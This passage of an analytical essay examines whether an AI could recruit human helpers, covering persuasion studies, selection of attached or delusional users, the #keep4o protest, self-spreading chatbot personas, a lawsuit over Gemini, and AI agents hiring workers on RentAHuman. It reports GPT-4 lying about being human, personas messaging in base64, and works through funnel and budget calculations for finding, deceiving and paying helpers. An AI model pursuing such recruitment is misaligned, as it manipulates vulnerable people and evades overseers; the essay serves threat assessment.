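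Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the results show what the AI added to ordinary persuasion. The charities and investments were invented, but participants believed they were spending real bonus money.

| Request | Most it could cost | Comparison | Effect of the AI | Study |
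|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | A name, an email address and a few clicks | Neutral chat | 12.8 points more people signed in one experiment, 19.7 in another | Hackenburg and colleagues on petitions |
| Click a screen up to 100 times to raise money | Some boredom | Neutral chat | 2.3 more clicks | Hackenburg and colleagues on petitions |
| Give to Save the Children | £1 | Neutral chat | 21 pence more per person | Hackenburg and colleagues on debaters and canvassers |
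| Choose a sponsored book | Nothing | Search engine | 61.2% instead of 22.4% | Salvi and colleagues |
| Keep the book and forgo cash | $1 | Search engine | No significant difference | Salvi and colleagues |
| Give to a civic group | £3 | One-sided cards | 14.7% instead of 12.1%, not significant | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Stake a bonus on an investment | £1 | One-sided cards | 62% instead of 52% | Akbulut and colleagues |

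Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other experiments on petition signing and found that their own effect was comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger. The effect on donations was less impressive. Participants in the fundraising round earned about £12 an hour, so the researchers paid them roughly £2 for a ten-minute chat that brought in an extra 21 pence, which came from a bonus the participants hadn't been relying on.

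In the DeepMind policy experiments, the AI's advantage over the cards shrank as the request became more demanding. Among people who initially held the opposing view, 49% switched after talking to the AI instructed to manipulate, compared with 31% after reading the cards. The figures were 40% and 34% for signing a petition, and 15% and 12% for giving money. Investment did not follow this pattern, perhaps because those participants hoped to make money. An AI that can present a task as in the helper's own interest may not need to overcome much reluctance.

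In the book experiment, the chatbot greatly influenced which book people picked but didn't make them any more willing to give up a dollar for it. Salvi and colleagues take the result as a sign of real conviction, since people backed the chatbot's choices as often as their own. That seems fair, but redirecting someone who already wants a book is much easier than creating a willingness to pay. An AI that recruits someone already looking for work or a cause likewise only has to redirect them.

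Opinion and action may also respond to different kinds of persuasion. How much a version of the AI changed opinions about a petition was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it gained (0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of all the techniques, which included asking for small commitments first and helping people plan exactly how they would act, raised it by 23.7 points. The correlations are only modest evidence because they compare just 15 versions of the AI in one case and eight in the other. They also don't show that a person's opinion is unrelated to what they do.

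In the petition study, the AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not support the petition, but it gained signatures mostly among people who already did. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the American election, where chatbots made a candidate's existing supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote, by about 2.5 points, but had no significant effect on turnout among the other side. If this carries over to larger requests, an AI would do better to look for people who already share its stated cause than to convert those who don't.

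### Costs that people can't see

People can act against their own interests without realizing it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small scale. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a persuader pushed them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding.

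People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answers and to 62.4% when people did. Overall, participants followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9%. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, was significantly more persuasive than people only when arguing for a wrong answer.

These participants gave up money because of what an AI told them, but they never agreed to a sacrifice. An unwitting helper is in a similar position. Someone who thinks a parcel contains office equipment doesn't need courage to smuggle it, so the AI only has to make the cover story believable. The gap between holding an opinion and taking a risk for it is therefore a bigger obstacle when the helper has to understand the risk, as an organizer probably would sooner or later.

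In the book experiment, though, telling the chatbot to conceal that it was promoting anything cut its success rate from 61.2% to 40.7%. Fewer people noticed the steering, but 14.6% still reported some bias. Labeling the books as sponsored made no significant difference to how many people chose them.

### What the experiments can say about larger requests

None of these studies tests sustained, risky or illegal action. The most demanding requests took a few minutes or cost a few pounds. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so direct evidence on serious requests will probably have to come from actual incidents.

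The existing figures are hard to extend to acts that few people would do unprompted. Suppose people's willingness to do something follows a bell curve, and they act if it exceeds some threshold. If half of them would sign a petition anyway, a conversation that raises everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation brings the share to 69%, a gain of 19 percentage points, which is close to the larger petition result. If only one person in 1,000 would do something unprompted, the same conversation raises the share to about five in 1,000, a gain of less than half a percentage point.

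An AI that held 10,000 such conversations would end up with about 48 willing people instead of ten. That gain could matter to the AI, even though most experiments would be too small to detect it and a political campaign would have little use for it. The calculation assumes that a chat about a crime shifts willingness as much as a chat about a petition, which may well be false, because people might become more suspicious as the stakes rise. Many of the other 9,952 people might also tell someone about the request.

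### How long the effect lasts

An AI can ignore what a helper will think next month if it only needs a parcel collected this afternoon, but not if it needs an organizer for a year.

In the 707-issue study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, puts the figure for Lin and colleagues' American voters at about a third. The contest with debaters had the longest follow-up, with participants rating their opinions again five to ten months later. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

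The fundraising effect was less durable. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same participants another £1 and another chance to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave this time. Apparently, one good conversation can persuade someone to make a small donation, but not to donate regularly, much less to keep helping an AI do harm.

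### The sceptical case

Before chatbots, political scientists already had reason to doubt that mass persuasion has much effect. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and advertising in the United States. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact well before election day could shift preferences, but the shift usually faded before people voted.

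In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly that people check what they hear against what they already believe and how far they trust the speaker, and that propaganda mostly succeeds when it tells them what they were inclined to accept. He adds that even beliefs that sound sincere often lead to little action. During the 2016 American election campaign, a rumor spread that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. Mercier contrasts one believer, who went there with a rifle to free the children, with another who left the restaurant a one-star review.

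AI persuasion experiments don't refute any of this, because researchers pay people to sit through the conversation and so don't have to win their attention. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a 14-minute exchange is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Platforms may also demand proof of identity before an account can contact strangers.

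However, the same paper cites field experiments in which canvassers produced lasting changes in people's attitudes through long personal conversations. Such conversations are more like talking with a chatbot than leaflets or television advertisements are.

One reply to the sceptics is that a single chat with a stranger understates what an AI could do over months. People return to chatbots daily, and some respond unusually strongly. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can cause increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. Its experiments used simulated search results, social media posts and a voice assistant rather than persuasive conversations with a chatbot, so they support this reply only indirectly.

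The quiz experiment gives some evidence that an AI's persuasive advantage can shrink over repeated exchanges. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point of compliance with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After participants confidently rejected one of those arguments, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Participants did not lose trust in human persuaders in the same way.

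The result suggests that long contact helps an AI only while the AI seems reliable, though ten quiz questions are a poor model of a friendship. An AI could give honest, useful advice for a year and deceive its user only when it makes the one request that matters, as Sotala's imagined corporate adviser might. That would take patience and a good sense of when to ask, which a persuasive ten-minute conversation doesn't demonstrate.

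A second reply is that the average effect of persuasion matters more to a campaign than to an AI. A candidate needs to influence a large part of the electorate, but an AI that needs twenty helpers can fail with almost everyone it talks to, as long as it finds the few who would act and the rest don't report it.

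## Finding the few people who will act for a chatbot

A recruiter can get more helpers by being more convincing, or by asking more people and keeping the ones who agree. The second method, selection, finds people who would have responded strongly without better persuasion. Email fraudsters rely on it when they write to a million strangers. An AI system that talks to a billion people could do the same, and if one in a million would do something drastic for it, that would be a thousand people.

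A popular chatbot is also better placed than a fraudster because it doesn't have to win people's attention first. They start the conversation and describe their own troubles and beliefs.

### Spotting the right users

An AI still has to work out which users are willing to act for it. A chatbot normally can't see other copies' conversations, so to choose the best candidates from the whole user base, it would need access to the company's logs or some way for the copies to pool what they learn.

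Even with full access, rare traits are hard to detect, because a very accurate test may still flag more people without the trait than with it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this difficulty in looking for users in distress. Suppose one user in 100,000 would be a serious helper and an AI can classify 99% of users correctly. Among a billion users, it would find 9,900 of the 10,000 real candidates, but it would also pick about ten million people who would refuse. Only about one in 1,000 of the people it picked would be willing.

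Small, harmless requests could narrow the list. If each request were an independent test with the same accuracy, about 9% of the people left after the second test would be willing, and about 91% after the third. This assumption is generous, because someone who enjoys running errands for a chatbot may pass every small test and still refuse to commit a crime.

Selection can also happen without anything surveying all the users. If every copy of a chatbot makes the same kind of appeal to everyone, the people who respond strongly will show it by what they do next. The known cases look more like this than like a deliberate search for recruits.

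### How many people respond strongly

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The newsletter Platformer calculated that these shares represent 560,000 and 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and it warned that its estimates might change a lot as its methods improved.

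For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. The researchers found signs of actual distortion in 0.048% of the conversations, and signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message Claude had written, in 0.018%.

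Those percentages count conversations rather than people, so one heavy user can appear many times. They are also probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. Sharma and colleagues use a round number of 100 million conversations a day for illustration, and 0.018% of that would be 18,000 a day.

That is a lot of people acting under a chatbot's influence, but it doesn't mean 18,000 people a day would follow its orders. In the reality-distortion cases, users most often sought out the false beliefs themselves and built on them while Claude agreed. A system that endorses whatever its users already suspect has little control over what they end up believing or doing.

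Sharma and colleagues describe some users who handed over control to Claude, calling it "Master", asking its permission for basic decisions and deferring to it about money and physical safety. Severe deference was much rarer than severe vulnerability. But among conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion, deference and emotional attachment had the strongest association with signs of actual distortion. So an AI looking for people who would follow it would probably learn more from how they defer to it than from how distressed they are.

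### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a model many users liked for its warmth, from ChatGPT. It brought the model back after paying subscribers objected, then retired it in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement announcement that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts on X, in 38 languages. If OpenAI's 0.1% refers to roughly 800 million users, about 800,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o, and Wu's accounts equal less than 1% of that number. The comparison is rough, because people also protested elsewhere and OpenAI doesn't specify which users it counted. Still, it suggests that most people who prefer a model won't post about it, even though posting is free and legal.

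The protesters had several motives. Among the posts that gave a reason, Wu found that 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights and fair treatment, with some posts counted under two headings. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users relied on GPT-4o for work while others grieved for a companion, and that taking away users' choice helped turn complaints into protest.

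*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if the model has no wish to survive. GPT-4o didn't need to organize a campaign, because its users already had their own reasons to want it back.

Those users' campaign was the most effective of the cases here, because it changed a company's decision and kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. But they were customers openly asking for a product they had paid for, and an AI that needed secret help couldn't use that kind of pressure.

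### Personas that users spread

Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes people who put much more work into their chatbots. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found a pattern that quickly became common in April 2025, mostly among GPT-4o users. The chatbot took on a mystical persona that claimed to have awakened, and the user began to promote it. Users posted prompts that could bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They also saved files so that their own persona could continue on other models, and set up forums and websites. On many accounts, posts about the person's earlier interests stopped, and AI wrote nearly every new post.

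In one exchange, two personas wrote to each other in base64, an encoding that people can't read at a glance. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what the messages contained, which would make them unwitting helpers. The decoded messages included commitments to non-violence.

Lopez went looking for accounts like these, so the post can't show how common they are. The users mostly wrote, copied and posted material, which was cheap and legal. Some personas also produced plans for replacing the present civilization, plans that Lopez calls "very silly". Lopez's best guess is that most of the personas weren't malicious and that nobody intended the pattern to emerge.

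One commenter objects to calling the personas parasites. The commenter argues that people who believe a sentient being is in trouble will naturally try to help it, and that their behavior may just be misguided altruism. Lopez replies that the personas also gave users an inflated sense of their own importance. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, extends the parasite comparison and examines what it would predict.

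If the commenter is right that people act because they believe in a cause, that cause limits what an AI can recruit them to do. Someone who posts manifestos to help a trapped mind might refuse to hurt anyone for it, unless the AI convinced them that the harm served the same cause.

### Gavalas v. Google

One lawsuit describes a user taking much greater risks. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. The complaint alleges that its chatbot Gemini guided Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). Jonathan allegedly regarded Gemini as his wife and believed that it was conscious and trapped in a nearby warehouse. According to the complaint, he went there armed in late September 2025 to intercept a truck that never appeared.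 He killed himself a few days later. The suit describes about two months of interactions with the chatbot (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*).

These are unproven allegations. Google replies in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can give a warning and then return to the story. In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims really concern the chatbot's output and that such claims have consistently failed under product liability law (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026; Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). That argument is about the law, so it doesn't settle whether the events happened as the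 complaint describes.

If the complaint is accurate, a chatbot can lead someone to take grave risks within about two months. But a person's willingness to act may accomplish little. In this case, there was no truck to intercept, and the reported allegations describe a delusion rather than a plan that would have benefited Gemini.

In other cases, delusions can make people dangerous without leading them to carry out a task that is useful to an AI. O'Brien mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT intensified a man's paranoid delusions before he killed his mother. Tech Edition's *AI chatbots linked to rise in delusional thinking, report warns* describes a former civil servant in Northern Ireland who reportedly came to believe, after talking to the chatbot Grok, that people from its developer were coming to kill him. He armed himself and waited for them.

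### From a billion users to a handful

A huge user base can shrink quickly when multiplied by the three percentages below. The first comes from OpenAI's data-based estimate of emotional attachment, and the other two are invented.

| Group | Share of the previous group | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Users | | 1,000,000,000 |
| Respond strongly | 0.15% | 1,500,000 |
| Also have a useful skill or position | 1% | 15,000 |
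| Would also act on a serious request | 1% | 150 |

A group of 150 is more than enough for the twenty-task plan discussed earlier, if the AI can find them. But that number is very sensitive to the three guessed shares. If each share were a third as large, about six people would be left, and if each were a tenth as large, probably nobody would be. If each were three times as large, there would be about 4,000 people.

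OpenAI's figure also covers a single week. If strong attachment lasted a month and affected different people each month, nearly 20 million of the billion users would experience it over a year. But they wouldn't all be available at once, and many would have lost interest by the time the AI needed them.

Selection works best when many different people could do the job. Suppose an AI needs someone at a particular laboratory with 500 staff, all of whom use the chatbot. At the same rates, fewer than one of them on average would be strongly attached to it, and the chance that anyone there would act on a serious request would be below 1%. Having a billion users elsewhere wouldn't raise that chance, so the AI would have to persuade one of the 500 or use another means, such as payment.

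The first percentage is also a poor measure of who would obey, because OpenAI's categories are meant to identify people who may need care. Someone having a manic episode may be very hard to direct, and someone who loves a chatbot may still refuse to break the law for it. The estimates could also miss good candidates, such as an engineer who has concluded that AI systems deserve freedom but shows no sign of distress or unusual attachment.

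### Attachment without access or stability

Multiplying the shares as if they were independent probably overstates the result, because the people who respond most strongly may be less likely than average to have what a plan needs. Lopez found that the strongest predictors of involvement with the personas were heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. People with these characteristics can still have valuable skills, and Lopez also came across successful software developers. But some of these characteristics could make it harder to hold a sensitive job or carry out a complicated project.

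*Manipulating minds*, a report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the think tank RAND, examines whether AI-induced psychosis could become a national security threat. The researchers found 49 documented cases, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, they found that most of the reported cases involved earlier mental health conditions and that near-term effects are unlikely to reach people in key security roles. The researchers are more concerned that someone could deliberately manipulate high-risk people, or that more advanced AI could influence them.

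The Claude data partly fit this picture. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of conversations about software development. However, the topic of a conversation doesn't identify the person, because the same engineer might ask for help with both code and a failing marriage.

Strong attachment also tends to be unstable. Lopez reports that users often broke away from their personas after too blatant a lie, and that activity declined after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. So an AI could lose many of its helpers at once when a developer changes or withdraws a model. Developers can also identify some of these users in advance, since a classifier that counts heavily attached users can also flag them.

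People who work at AI companies may be an exception to the general pattern. They talk to models all day, and some of them have both technical skill and valuable access. If they were more likely than average to become attached, multiplying the shares as if these were independent would understate the danger where it matters most.

### Reaching and connecting other people

Better models could attract people whom today's chatbots do not. According to *Slightly super persuasion will do*, the most vulnerable users are probably more mentally ill than average, but smarter models are likely to affect more people who are not. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, making everyone half a standard deviation more responsive would raise the strongly attached share from 0.15% to about 0.7%. A shift of a full standard deviation would multiply the original share by about 16.

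A commenter on the post notes that young professionals, whose skills would be especially useful, seem surprisingly resistant to chatbots' appeal. By the commenter's rough count, most people who say they love GPT-4o or Claude are older, and about four-fifths are women. The commenter wonders whether the usual chatbot style puts young men off. If so, a different voice might be enough to reach them, and their current resistance is weak evidence of what a model designed to appeal to them could do.

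Trends so far don't show whether the group is growing. Sharma and colleagues found that potential for distortion seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback, but they couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the choice of what to submit had changed. OpenAI estimated that one update cut undesirable responses about emotional reliance by around 80%. Developers can evidently train models to encourage attachment less, even as the models become more capable.

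An AI could also get more from a small group by introducing its members to each other. The same commenter suggests that five slightly above-average people with different skills could be formidable if they trusted one another through a shared AI. In the example above, if 1% of the 1.5 million strongly attached users would act on a serious request, the AI would have 15,000 people to choose from. If each of the five skills it needed occurred independently in one person in 100, almost certainly none of them would have all five, but about 150 would have each skill, so the AI could assemble a team.

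This is the strongest reason to think that finding willing people could get an AI more than isolated errands. The commenter imagines the AI as a rallying point for people unhappy with the status quo, rather than as a mastermind. The #keep4o campaign gives that idea some support, because thousands of strangers gathered around one model with no sign that it was directing them. But they needed only a shared demand, which they could all repeat in public. A team of five specialists with a secret project needs someone to decide who meets whom, what each person should know and who does which part of the work.

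## Paying people who have not been persuaded of anything

The members of such a team wouldn't need any feelings about a chatbot if somebody paid them. Most workers don't share their employer's aims, and many don't know what those aims are. A courier, for example, rarely learns why a customer wants a package. An AI that can pay people therefore doesn't have to change their minds, and it can recruit from a far larger group than the few users who would act out of love or conviction.

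A paid worker may need very little explanation. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an El País article, describes an offer of €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall in Porto, Portugal, for ten minutes and record a video. The listing, on the website RentAHuman, didn't include a reason, and someone did the job. Few people would do something so pointless just because a chatbot argued for it. But the job was also harmless, public and short, which helps explain why €9 was enough.

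### The TaskRabbit test

In the best-known case of an AI hiring someone, from 2023, OpenAI's model GPT-4 paid a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help it past a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. OpenAI included an excerpt in its safety report on the model. *The TaskRabbit example*, the full account by ARC Evals, which ran the test, suggests that the worker took the job for the money and that researchers did much of the other work, though people usually retell the case as a story about deception because the model lied about being human.

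The researchers gave the model both the plan and the means to carry it out. Their instructions told it that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a paid service that solves them, and that its task was to hire someone to open an account with that service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and interpreted unclear commands generously.

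GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker and answered messages. The worker opened the account within about 20 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and decided to pass the problem to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher replaced that reasoning with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model followed the reminder, and the worker solved a CAPTCHA.

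Then a second puzzle appeared, and the worker jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide this and claimed to have a vision impairment, a lie no one had suggested to it. The worker had already accepted the job, opened the account and solved a puzzle, so the lie kept the worker on the job but played no part in the hiring. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before trying the worker's answer. The CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

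ARC Evals gave the model this help to explore what slightly better models might do, and removed it from later tests. The episode is good evidence that even a 2023 model could agree on terms with a stranger and lie plausibly in a short chat, but not that it could have thought of hiring someone, found the money or finished the job.

### How a hire works on RentAHuman

Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people without a researcher at the keyboard. Open Skill Index's *Skills rentahuman* reproduces Liteplo's instructions for agents. Together with the site's front page, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, they describe roughly this sequence:

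1. **Connection.** A human operator links the agent to an account, for instance by typing a short code into the site. Without this, the agent can read workers' profiles but can't post jobs or send messages.
2. **Posting.** The agent writes a title and description, sets a fixed or hourly price, and states how many people it wants, from one to 500. It can also search by skill, city and rate, and write to one person directly.
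3. **Application.** Workers apply, and the agent can compare their profiles and reviews.
4. **Assignment.** The agent accepts or rejects each applicant with a single command.
5. **Proof.** The worker does the job and sends evidence, such as a photo.
6. **Payment.** The platform holds the money in escrow until the customer approves the work. In a direct hire, the worker receives it automatically two days after the deadline, and an agent that dislikes the result has to open a dispute.

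The site therefore handles much of the task of reaching people and getting them to agree, and its reviews help a little with choosing among them. The agent still has to know what to ask for and whether it got it. The rule on direct hires penalizes an agent that checks slowly, because the payment goes out anyway.

Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes an agent that hired a man named Karim to film the release of a lobster but couldn't check his work because it couldn't see photos or video. Its human operators had to tell it that the clip didn't show the release, and it then scolded Karim. Models that can read images would need less of this help, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as adequate proof.

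Agents can also deal poorly with applicants. WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work through the site for $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*, Rogers then applied for a $110 delivery job, and when he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He had earned nothing after two days.

### Who posts the jobs

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings publicly visible on February 20, about two weeks after the site opened. The median pay was $25 per worker. At least 99 listings (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post directly instead of filling in the web page.

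The share of listings posted programmatically is only a rough guide to how many employers were AI agents, because a person can write a script that posts jobs and an agent can use an ordinary browser and pass for a human user. Some of the posting was clearly automated, such as the 20 listings that one account put up, typically 28 seconds apart. Programmatic posting was heaviest in the first few days and then fell to 24.3% of new listings, so early enthusiasts may account for much of it.

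Three months later, on May 31, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 listings that asked someone to do a task. The site's labels attributed 676 of them (87%) to humans and 71 to an agent or bot. Those 71 came from 19 display names.

These labels are weak evidence on their own, because users or the platform set them and outsiders can't verify them. In the February sample, 300 of the 303 listings carried the human label, which must include at least 96 of the 99 that came through programmatic channels. But Liteplo gave a similar account, telling Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents. This seems believable, because the founder of a marketplace for AI employers has little reason to understate their number. In October 2026, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for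 two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them.

### Profiles and completed work

By December 2026 RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, but its front page didn't show how many jobs had been completed. A profile is weak evidence that somebody will work. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer describes signing up from Iran, mostly out of curiosity, and being told that paid tasks were not available there.

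According to Liteplo's profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, the service had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. It sells a verification subscription for $9.99 a month. If all the revenue came from subscriptions, about 2,000 people were paying, or one user in 250, and the revenue would not be evidence that anyone had finished a job.

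Of the February listings, 168 were open on the day of the count, 50 were cancelled, 39 had a worker assigned, 37 were marked completed and nine were partly filled. These status labels are the best guide to how much hiring took place, because Mehta and Deshkumar's totals for applications and filled places contradict each other. Even the "completed" figure may overstate hiring, since a customer can close a listing without accepting anyone. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent a screenshot as proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid.

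In May, 404 of the 779 listings were already cancelled. YeckehZaare doesn't treat these as failed jobs, because customers can cancel for many reasons, and the study measures what listings ask for rather than what workers do. Two rival markets had only one listing between them.

Weak demand for workers is not much of an obstacle for an AI trying to hire them, since fewer rival customers leave more people free. When an agent offered $90 for the design of a robot body, 31 people applied. Evidence about reliability is missing, because neither study measured how often workers did what they had agreed to.

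### Buying reliability

If the tasks are simple, an AI can make up for unreliable workers by hiring more of them. In the twenty-task plan discussed earlier, where each helper succeeds 80% of the time, an AI that can't check the work could hire several people for every task and need only one of them to succeed. At the February median of $25 each, this would cost little.

| Workers hired for each task | Total cost | Chance that the plan works |
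|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 1% |
| 2 | $1,000 | 44% |
| 3 | $1,500 | 85% |
| 4 | $2,000 | 97% |

For errands, a modest budget could replace both persuasiveness and much of the supervision. This is probably the best case for the substitution objection, but it is narrow. The 80% figure is invented, and a mistake in the AI's own instructions would make all four workers fail at once. The approach also works only for tasks that can be duplicated without harm, such as photographing a building, and not for tasks like renting an office. Somebody still has to come up with the right twenty tasks.

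### What a market sells well

A market like this suits tasks that are short, independent and checkable. In the February sample, an automated system posted seven listings that asked people to phone a public library with a question and send the answer to a web address that software could read. Each call took minutes, didn't depend on the others and had a definite answer.

YeckehZaare found that 48.5% of the May listings required physical action, which software can't take by itself. Many listings also demanded evidence, with 57.8% asking for written confirmation, 37.1% for photos, 30.9% for proof of the worker's identity and 26.6% for video. On YeckehZaare's scale of how much a worker must reveal or do, from 0 to 5, 56.2% of listings scored 4 or 5. Some of this evidence may be the work itself, as when someone is hired to take a photo. Still, one would expect this pattern from customers who can't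 check the work in person.

Some large goals can be divided into pieces like these. A JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical agent that learns a person's daily routine by paying several strangers to note one ordinary fact each, without any of them seeing the purpose. It argues that any competent assistant can divide a goal this way. That is fair for collecting facts, because each one can be observed separately. But the tasks in setting up a hidden computer depend on one another, so an AI that paid people to do each task would still have to fit the work together.

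*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a more ambitious scenario, in which a user tells an agent to make a lot of money and it builds a pyramid scheme. Hired workers set up the company and organize the meetings. But the agent writes the plan and designs the accounts, so the scenario assumes the agent already has much of the organizational competence that people were supposed to supply.

### What a market sells badly

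This kind of hiring is poorly suited to long jobs because workers fall ill, lose interest or find better pay, and they need the continuing direction that an employer gives regular staff. Only 19.4% of the May listings required work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion.

Skilled work is available. Liteplo mentions photography, security audits and software testing, but he also told Pérez Colomé that the jobs are basic for now because the site is concentrating on tasks anyone can do. Price is one obstacle to buying more skill. At $60 an hour, a full-time organizer would cost about $120,000 a year, compared with $2,000 for all the errands in the table. The AI would also have trouble telling a good organizer from a bad one, and a marketplace with few completed jobs has few useful reviews.

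Secret work is even less suited to these platforms, because outsiders can see public listings. Both research teams read hundreds of them without logging in. A private message avoids that, but the platform can still keep records of the conversation and the payment, and the proof that the work was done may be a dated photograph of it.

Illegal work does appear on these sites. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted suspicious February listings into six classes of abuse, which broadly involve false identities, account security, sign-up rewards, artificial popularity on social media and information gathering. No class had more than 12 listings, and people rather than AI agents were probably behind many of them. Some openly dishonest offers drew dozens of applications, though that doesn't show that anyone did the work. They also cite earlier studies in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary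 freelancing site, involved abuse. So minor online fraud had both customers and workers long before AI agents could hire anyone.

Innocent jobs can also look sinister. An agent posted a listing for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a certain door in Barcelona at an exact time, and the researchers classed it as security-relevant. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes the listing, which explains that the drink was for the agent's own user, who would be waiting there.

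Serious crime is harder to buy than minor fraud. Established sites forbid it, as Amazon Mechanical Turk does in its *Acceptable Use Policy*, and simple screening rules would have flagged about one in six of the February listings. Workers who understand the risk will also charge for it. Someone who sees a 5% chance of losing $100,000 in fines and earnings should want at least $5,000 extra, which is 200 times the median payment. If the AI hides the purpose, the worker won't ask for that extra money, so an AI with little money has more reason to lie.

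### Whose money and whose name

An AI can't open a bank account or sign a contract as itself, because no legal system treats it as a person. It usually acts with its user's money and identity, using a card and a login that the user provides. According to JURIST, the worker's contract must then be with someone else, perhaps the developer, the account holder or the platform, but the law hasn't settled which.

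A misaligned agent could exploit this arrangement without stealing anything. If a company lets its agent spend $5,000 a month on errands, one more $25 job may go unnoticed. Some markets guard against this. Implexa's *getterdone* describes a rival service that requires the user to confirm every paid action and enforces spending limits on its own servers.

An AI could partly avoid the banks by using cryptocurrency, because software can control a digital wallet without a bank's approval. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists cryptocurrency among the site's payment methods, though in February only 13 of the 303 listings set their price in it. The AI would still have to earn or steal the money, and it would still need a human operator's account to post on RentAHuman.

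A company might provide a more lasting identity. In 1986, according to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described a corporation that gradually replaces its workers and managers with machines, buys back its own shares and ends up with no people in it. He thought nothing in corporate law prevented this. But a person has to register the company, and banks generally want to know who controls it.

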